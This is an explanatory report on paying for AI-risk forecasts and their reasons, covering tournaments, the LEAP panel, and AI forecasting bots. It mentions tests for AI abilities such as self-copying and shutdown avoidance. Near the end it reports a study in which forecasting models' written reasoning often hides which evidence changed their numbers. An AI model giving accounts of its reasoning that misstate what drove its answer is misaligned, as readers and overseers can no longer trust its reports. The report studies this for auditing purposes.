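A forecaster might want to exaggerate to influence the last forecaster. But at least ten people with their own evidence forecast after her, and if that is enough to overwhelm her influence, honesty is her best strategy. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so they all score zero and earn less than they would in an honest market.

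The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are strict substitutes. Brown and McCormick conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) that these markets cannot be truthful without shared starting beliefs. Neither assumption fits AI risk well, because forecasters disagree from the start and much of their evidence is probably complementary. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work.

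*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a market settled on its own price is a bubble with no fundamental value. It also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had believed that the real results would decide their pay.

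A self-resolving market also pays only for numbers. Osipov and Osipov's play-money market adds a chat where traders profit by buying first and then publishing evidence. Their proof assumes that traders can fully verify true evidence and ignore anything they cannot verify. An engineer with confidential test results could convince these traders only by leaking the documents.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for evidence and using it to settle the market. Its main example is a market on which language model is better at a given task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and the market closes once it has a set number, say 100. If one model gets 60 right and the other 40, the market picks the winner at random with odds that favour the first, for instance 88% to 12%. One extra question therefore changes the odds slightly instead of deciding the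 result, which limits what a trader can gain by submitting only questions her favourite gets right. A language model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions.

This suits questions whose evidence comes in many small, comparable pieces, unlike the question of an AI catastrophe, where one good argument may outweigh fifty weak ones. Hossain and colleagues also assume that traders already have their evidence, so their results do not cover an engineer who must first spend $5,000 to find some. Combining markets with reasons is hard in general. Brown and McCormick spent the autumn of 2025 trying to reward traders for transparent reasoning about linked claims, but found no version that met their goals without opening the market to damaging attacks or other failures.

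### Comment prizes, paid forecasters and essay prizes

Sponsors can avoid most of this complexity by paying someone to judge the reasons. A comment prize is the cheapest method. The Metaculus Cup's comment prizes cost $1,500, and the judges don't have to wait for a question to resolve. Like the persuasiveness formula, the prize rules reward comments that change readers' minds, but they don't check whether readers ended up closer to the truth. In their 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues suggest having outside judges assess creativity, logical rigour and factual accuracy. Only factual accuracy is easy to verify, so writers can still gain by learning what the judges like.

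A sponsor can also hire proven forecasters by the hour and make written reasons a condition of payment. If five people each spend ten hours on a question at $100 an hour, she pays $5,000 and gets five considered explanations. As under a flat fee, the forecasters lose nothing by sharing their reasoning, but being right benefits them only through a reputation that brings in later work. On questions about 2050, that reputation may depend on whether clients liked earlier reports, so forecasters have some reason to tell clients what those clients already believe. Including a few questions that resolve within a year would help the sponsor decide whom to hire again.

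Essay prizes pay for arguments alone. A foundation might offer $50,000 for the essay that most changes its judges' minds about AI risk. The prize doesn't depend on an outcome or on track records, so it can attract a scientist who would never join a forecasting tournament, and the foundation can publish every entry. But the prize rewards changing the judges' forecasts without ever checking those forecasts against the outcome. Suppose the judges start at 20% and a writer believes the true figure is 10%. Persuading them of her own view would move them ten points. An alarming essay that took them to 60% would move them forty points and be more likely to win, even though, by her own estimate, it would raise their expected squared error by 0.24. Most entrants would also earn nothing. With 200 entries, the average payment would be $250 for what may be weeks of work.

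A foundation could reduce the danger by testing the shortlisted essays on forecasters. It would ask a group for probabilities on several dozen AI questions that resolve within a year, have them read an essay, and ask again. Once the questions resolved, the foundation could use the persuasiveness formula to estimate whether the essay had made its readers more accurate. The estimate would be very noisy and would cover only the near future, so an essay that did well could still be wrong about 2050.

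| Scheme | Main cost to the sponsor | What earns money | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness score | Many resolved questions, and two forecasts from every reader | Making readers more accurate | Friends who pretend to learn, rivals who pretend not to |
| Supervisor who requires reasons | A skilled supervisor, and a wait for the outcome | Improving the supervisor's forecast | Filler in place of reasons |
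| Reciprocal scoring | Two separate groups of proven forecasters | Predicting the other group | Copying published forecasts, or colluding across groups |
| Self-resolving market | A long line of informed forecasters | Moving the forecast towards the final one | Collusion with later forecasters |
| Evidence market | Checking every submission | Evidence and accurate bets | Submitting only favourable evidence |
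| Comment prize | A small prize and the judges' time | Pleasing the judges | Writing to the judges' taste |
| Paid forecasters | Fees for every hour | Doing the work and being hired again | Telling the client what she wants to hear |
| Essay prize | A large prize and expert judges | Changing the judges' minds | Arguing for whatever will move them most |

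## What the AI-risk forecasting exercises found

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these payments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. They also paid bonuses to people who both predicted other participants' forecasts well and wrote persuasive rationales, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

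### Four months of argument

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. These were the final medians for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, killing at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
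| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

For AI, "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. That threshold mattered a great deal because many people with low estimates thought an AI might kill billions but would struggle to reach everyone in remote places. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Others with low estimates cited decades of exaggerated claims about AI, or thought it would need new breakthroughs before it could pose such a threat. People with high estimates cited AI's rapid progress over the past decade and described ways it could cause a disaster, such as by designing a pathogen or drawing armed forces into a nuclear war.

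A minister can use these arguments selectively. If she fears the collapse of her country more than literal extinction, she can discount the low estimates that depend on people surviving in places like the Sahara.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%). The superforecasters may have thought that AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk.

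### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months, neither side had moved the other much, despite the payments for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

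The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts has a more innocent explanation, since someone who believes AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should also give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimate is harder to excuse because it is a mistake about the views of people in the same tournament.

Participants offered more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question, then waited more than a week for teammates' comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Some answers were plainly careless, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. These are the memories of a few people who chose to post online, but the dropout rates, 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters,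 lend them some support. The bonus for persuading others gave participants little incentive if their teammates had stopped reading.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore be because more of the experts had spent years around arguments about AI risk.

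The institute found that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If that skill is a sign of good judgement about the distant future, the low estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters' advantage in this skill came from predicting other superforecasters, and superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already have known one another's views.

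Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording would have affected tournament participants less, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be enough to close the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

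### What had happened by 2025

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about how well AI systems would do on particular benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

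| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But the same general improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent tests.

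Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts' forecasts on green technology help to explain why they had no overall lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

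Individual participants were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining the participants' forecasts into a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A minister who wants next year's figure for such a quantity can therefore start by extending the trend, but neither rule is useful for forecasting an AI catastrophe, which has no trend to extend.

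The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on early questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently rate AI risk higher or lower than the least accurate quarter. Thirty-eight questions, spread over several subjects, are a weak basis for ranking people, and a difference may still appear. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

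### Eight weeks on one disagreement

If the tournament failed to change minds because people made too little effort, a smaller and more demanding exercise should have done better. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The institute recruited eleven "concerned" participants, all experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, including video calls.

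At the start of the exercise, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Laziness can't explain this, and misunderstanding probably can't either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader did notice, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

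The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

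Some invented figures show why even a good crux does so little to narrow disagreement. If a concerned participant sees a 60% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities, she might raise her forecast from 25% to 27% if they do and lower it to 22% if they don't. A sceptic who sees a 20% chance might go from 0.1% to 0.5% or to almost zero. The gap between the two starts at 24.9 points, and would widen to 26.5 if testers find the abilities or narrow to 22 if they don't. If the chance of finding them is 40%, halfway between the participants' estimates, the expected gap is 23.8 points. Both would learn something from the result, but it would mostly resolve their own doubts rather than the disagreement between them.

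The concerned participants and the sceptics were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts, were about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about whether lethal new technologies would appear, or whether an AI would harmfully seek power in practice. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy, which public debates dwell on, were weak cruxes for both groups, so benchmark scores and growth figures will probably not settle the argument. A government that paid for tests of dangerous abilities would do more to settle it, because both groups said they would take notice of the results.

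The written arguments also showed that the two groups agreed more than their forecasts for 2100 suggested. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the concerned group 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They differed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

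The disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics began from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Nobody can score either starting point by 2030, but an official can see that the choice between 0.12% and 20% depends heavily on which comparison she finds more apt.

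### How LEAP pays and what it collects

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, has surveyed a larger group every month since June 2025, and asks less work of them. Its 339 experts comprise 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP pays people for taking part and adds rewards for accuracy based on proper scoring rules, which is possible because some questions resolve within months. Accuracy on the 2050 questions can't be rewarded for decades.

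Panellists give their reasons in the survey, and the institute publishes its analysis afterwards, so nobody can copy a rationale in time to improve a rival forecast in that round. Panellists therefore have little to lose by being frank, but they also have little time for each question. The first three surveys contained 18 questions in total, many asking about several dates, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question. Superforecasters took 90 minutes per survey, and 47% of their rationales ran to over 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

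For each question, the institute compares the reasons given by people with high and low forecasts and publishes a summary with quotations. Participants wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. The general public wrote nearly two-thirds of them, and experts and superforecasters wrote the rest, a little over 600,000.

Recruitment could have skewed the results. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those the institute first planned to invite but 28% of those who answered, while the share of employees of top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results. Forecasts also differed little between professions, such as economists and computer scientists. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (8%) showed a statistically significant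 difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of LEAP's best-known findings was wrong as first published. On 10 November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outdoes any human software engineer, would best describe AI in 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" over "slow" and "moderate" at the end of 2030.

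The two can differ a lot. A panellist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it came and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it did not. Her best prediction of the vote is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%,

more than twice the probability she believes.

A reader checked the question's full wording in the report's appendix and pointed out the error on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another reader worked through the mathematics, and within weeks the institute corrected its report and announcement. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Some experts may not have meant this, since at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question were about the probability of rapid progress.

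The institute had a good reason for its odd wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the organisers can still score the forecasts by counting votes. The reader's original complaint was about the scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no better option to choose.

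The institute defended its main findings, which did not depend on this one question and did not change after the correction. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the institute had published the question in full. It could avoid the problem next time by asking two questions, one for each panellist's own probability and one for the vote.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, produced the experts' 62% forecast for 2050. It also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for these forecasts twice, once assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert gave these answers:

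| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The split lets readers apply their own view of how fast AI will progress. A minister who gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets a risk of 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% by 2050. If later news persuades her that rapid progress is 75% likely, she can revise this to 4% without another survey. This doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, because experts may picture a world of rapid progress as more reckless in other ways that slowing the technology might not change.

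Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A government can do something about this disagreement by deciding in advance how it would respond to a first serious incident.

Panellists also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. But it was evidence against the argument, made by many who expected a late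 restriction, that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

### LEAP's first results

Some of LEAP's short-range forecasts are already clearly wrong. The median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that could take a doctoral student days. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that they reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people three hours, with an 80% success rate. It passed that mark in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were already earning $100 billion a year by July.

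Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate, because most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now, and none has occurred.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they were. If someone forecasts that an AI will reach a given score by December 2026, a reader may see by April that the forecast was too low, but can't tell until December whether it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain the largest misses. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which was above average, but AI systems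 had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

### What Metaculus's record can and cannot settle

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement pointed out that Metaculus and the Samotsvety group both gave higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk than the average superforecaster, and that both had done very well in Astral Codex Ten's forecasting contest two years running. The commenter thought there was a decent chance that some groups reliably beat superforecasters and also rate AI as more dangerous, but admitted that two groups are a tiny sample. General forecasting contests also test skills other than judgement about AI.

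Metaculus's record on AI disasters is not much help yet, because its scores would look nearly the same for years whether its forecasts of rare disasters were right or ten times too low. For example, it gave a 1% chance of a disastrous AI cyberattack on infrastructure before 2025, and the question resolved No. That outcome was 99% likely if the true chance was 1%, and 90% likely if it was 10%, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. It would take more than 30 such results, all independent, to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

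Metaculus's 80% forecast of a disastrous AI malfunction before 2032 is a better test. If no such malfunction happens, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

Until then, readers can judge the 80% only by the reasons given for it. Metaculus forecasters often give none, whereas LEAP asks every panellist for reasons. But Metaculus forecasters can change their numbers on the day of an important discovery. LEAP's catastrophe forecasts date from June 2026, and much has happened in AI since then.

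### Why the mathematics forecasts were wrong

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

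AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an OpenAI model settled the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

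Something with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't prove that the experts judged badly. Todd reports a worse forecast from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. But LEAP also missed in the same direction on FrontierMath and programming, and the published rationales help explain this miss.

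Many people with low forecasts relied on the historical rate of solutions. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution by anyone was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' median forecasts were almost exactly the same. The match may be a coincidence, but it means their medians for those years were no higher than they would be if AI only helped with solutions that mathematicians were going to reach anyway.

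Others with low forecasts argued that current models could apply known techniques but could not invent the new concepts these problems needed. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027 for a similar reason, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. The proofs refute that argument, or at least show that a solution needed less invention than they supposed. Many of those with high forecasts gave reasons that held up well, such as that computers can check mathematics and that models could work with tools such as Lean. They also singled out Navier-Stokes, but mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company was close to solving it, and OpenAI solved it first.

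Another group expected a "No" because of the prize rules. At least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, so they thought even a brilliant proof would come too late for the 2027 deadline. If the question can't resolve "Yes" until the prize is awarded, they may still be right, since a proof published in September 2026 cannot win before September 2028. A forecaster who gave 2% for this reason would then score as well as one who gave 2% because she thought AI incapable of original mathematics. On a betting market, both would have sold "Yes" shares, with the same effect on the price. Only their written reasons show which of them was mistaken about AI.

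That matters for the forecasts of catastrophe, because they may rest on the same beliefs. Two panellists might both give AI a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. One believes there is a 10% chance of AI that surpasses the best humans, and a 4% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The other puts those chances at 80% and 0.5%. If the proofs raise the first panellist's 10% to 50%, her forecast of catastrophe should rise to 2%. Even if the second became certain that such an AI would arrive, his forecast should rise only to 0.5%.

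Evidence from the 2022 tournament suggests that many superforecasters are closer to the second panellist. In a follow-up survey, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The same assumption raised AI experts' estimate from 2% to 6%. Even after granting the experts' main point about progress, the superforecasters' estimate was a sixth of the experts', up from about a ninth. Their poor record on the speed of AI progress is a reason to raise their estimates, but most of the disagreement is about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a mathematical proof is not evidence about that.

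The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's eighth survey repeated a question from 2025 for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040. If LEAP also repeats the catastrophe questions, readers can check whether the panellists who wrote that AI could not do original mathematics have changed their forecasts now that it has done so.

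## Forecasts and reasons written by AI systems

Experts on the LEAP panel give each question only a few minutes and may not see it again for a year. An AI forecaster can answer the same question whenever the news changes and write out its reasons each time. It has no money at stake, so it loses nothing by sharing those reasons. If its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters, a minister may no longer have to choose between an accurate forecast and a good explanation.

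### How an AI forecaster works

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI system made by FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources, according to the blog's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Its explanation was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that trials and approval would leave little time before 2040, that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that nobody counts colds nationally. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

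Most such systems lead a general language model through a fixed series of steps. The simple bots that Metaculus runs for comparison first search for news. They then give the model the question, its resolution rules and a summary of the news, and ask it to write how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario that would lead to each outcome. The model writes a rationale before giving a probability. The bot does this five times and combines the answers, which limits the effect of a single bad forecast. If the five probabilities are 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 60%, the median is still 15%.

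More elaborate systems do more research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one made by Cassi AI, which breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

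An AI system has nothing to lose by explaining its forecasts, but the company that owns it may. Preseen says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch says its AI is beating the stock market. Both companies also offer forecasts to outsiders, who want the reasons behind them. A company that both trades on its forecasts and offers them to others has a motive to hold back the most valuable ones until it has traded, so a government buying forecasts should ask whether the supplier also bets.

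### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of its professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their accuracy and clear rationales. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. The bots had an hour and a half for each question and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so the choice did not favor bots that happened to do well against the professionals.

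The bot team's score works like Metaculus's peer score, with the professional team as its only rival, so a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
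| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 59.8%. The bots have almost closed the gap in about a year. The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in summer 2026 and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Pooling more bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

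De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, also points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research. Some of the human forecasters' accuracy may therefore come from AI.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points earlier in 2026 and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November.

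In July the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

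Within days, Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Each question had about eight forecasters, while the company normally uses at least 16 and lets them confer, according to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of the results then available, but it no longer holds after the spring and summer results.

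Good Judgment's other objection was that the systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question. One older model, GPT-4.5, repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test on past interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only equalled the market. The system wrote in its rationale for one decision that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so in this case the written reasons did show readers where the number came from.

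Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

on which perfect forecasts get 100 and answering 50% to everything gets 50. In August 2026, someone who copied every price shown would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying.

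Dominus's main result compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price shown to the forecasters and more accurate. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. An entry could do worse than the newer price and still have improved on the price it was given.

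Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that they are unlikely to be two lucky entries out of 527, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is a fair defence of the superforecasters, although their score rests on only 57 questions. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for doing so well on the same leaderboard.

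On short-range questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but most other systems do not. It is harder to establish how much of the best systems' accuracy comes from market prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, but they lacked the search tools that the leading systems use.

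If AI systems rely heavily on market prices, they cannot replace the markets. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI-driven attack on a power grid at 20%, and an AI system reports 21% with a page of reasons. The minister might stop subsidising the market, since the AI system is cheaper and provides reasons. The engineer who was spending $5,000 to investigate would then stop, and the system's next forecast would lose its best source. Many questions about AI risk have no busy market, so a system's record on questions with market prices may exaggerate how well it would do on those without a busy market.

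Another reason Alexander expects markets to survive is that, when two AI systems disagree, a market can show which one wins money from the other. Cheap AI traders could also bet on thousands of questions too obscure to attract people.

### Publishing the machine's reasons

Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems made by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Only the AI forecasts come with written reasons. Readers can search the reasons and see which questions have since resolved.

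A reader can find the point on which two systems differ and check it, but the numbers are harder to compare because they date from different times. Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts answered by 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. A gap between Mantic and Metaculus may therefore reflect eight weeks of news. The experts also answered only six of the questions and gave no written reasons, so when they disagree with an AI system, a reader can examine only the system's reasons.

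### Whether the reasons produced the number

Like people, AI systems may settle on a number first and find arguments for it later. But researchers can test an AI system by removing one article from what it has read and running the forecast again, which is impossible with people.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran 1,303 tests in which they removed an article from the material given to a small language model trained for forecasting. In 460 cases, this moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles, so a reader would not have known from it that the missing article mattered. The researchers measured changes in wording, so they may have missed some changes in meaning.

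The model disclosed its use of false evidence more often. When the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, it adopted the claim and cited it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. These citations help with auditing, but the model accepted almost any plausible article, which is bad for accuracy.

In another test, they made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning. On 67% of questions it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A long chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the system worked its answer out step by step. The reasons could still be true, since a person who knows an answer at once can also explain it correctly.

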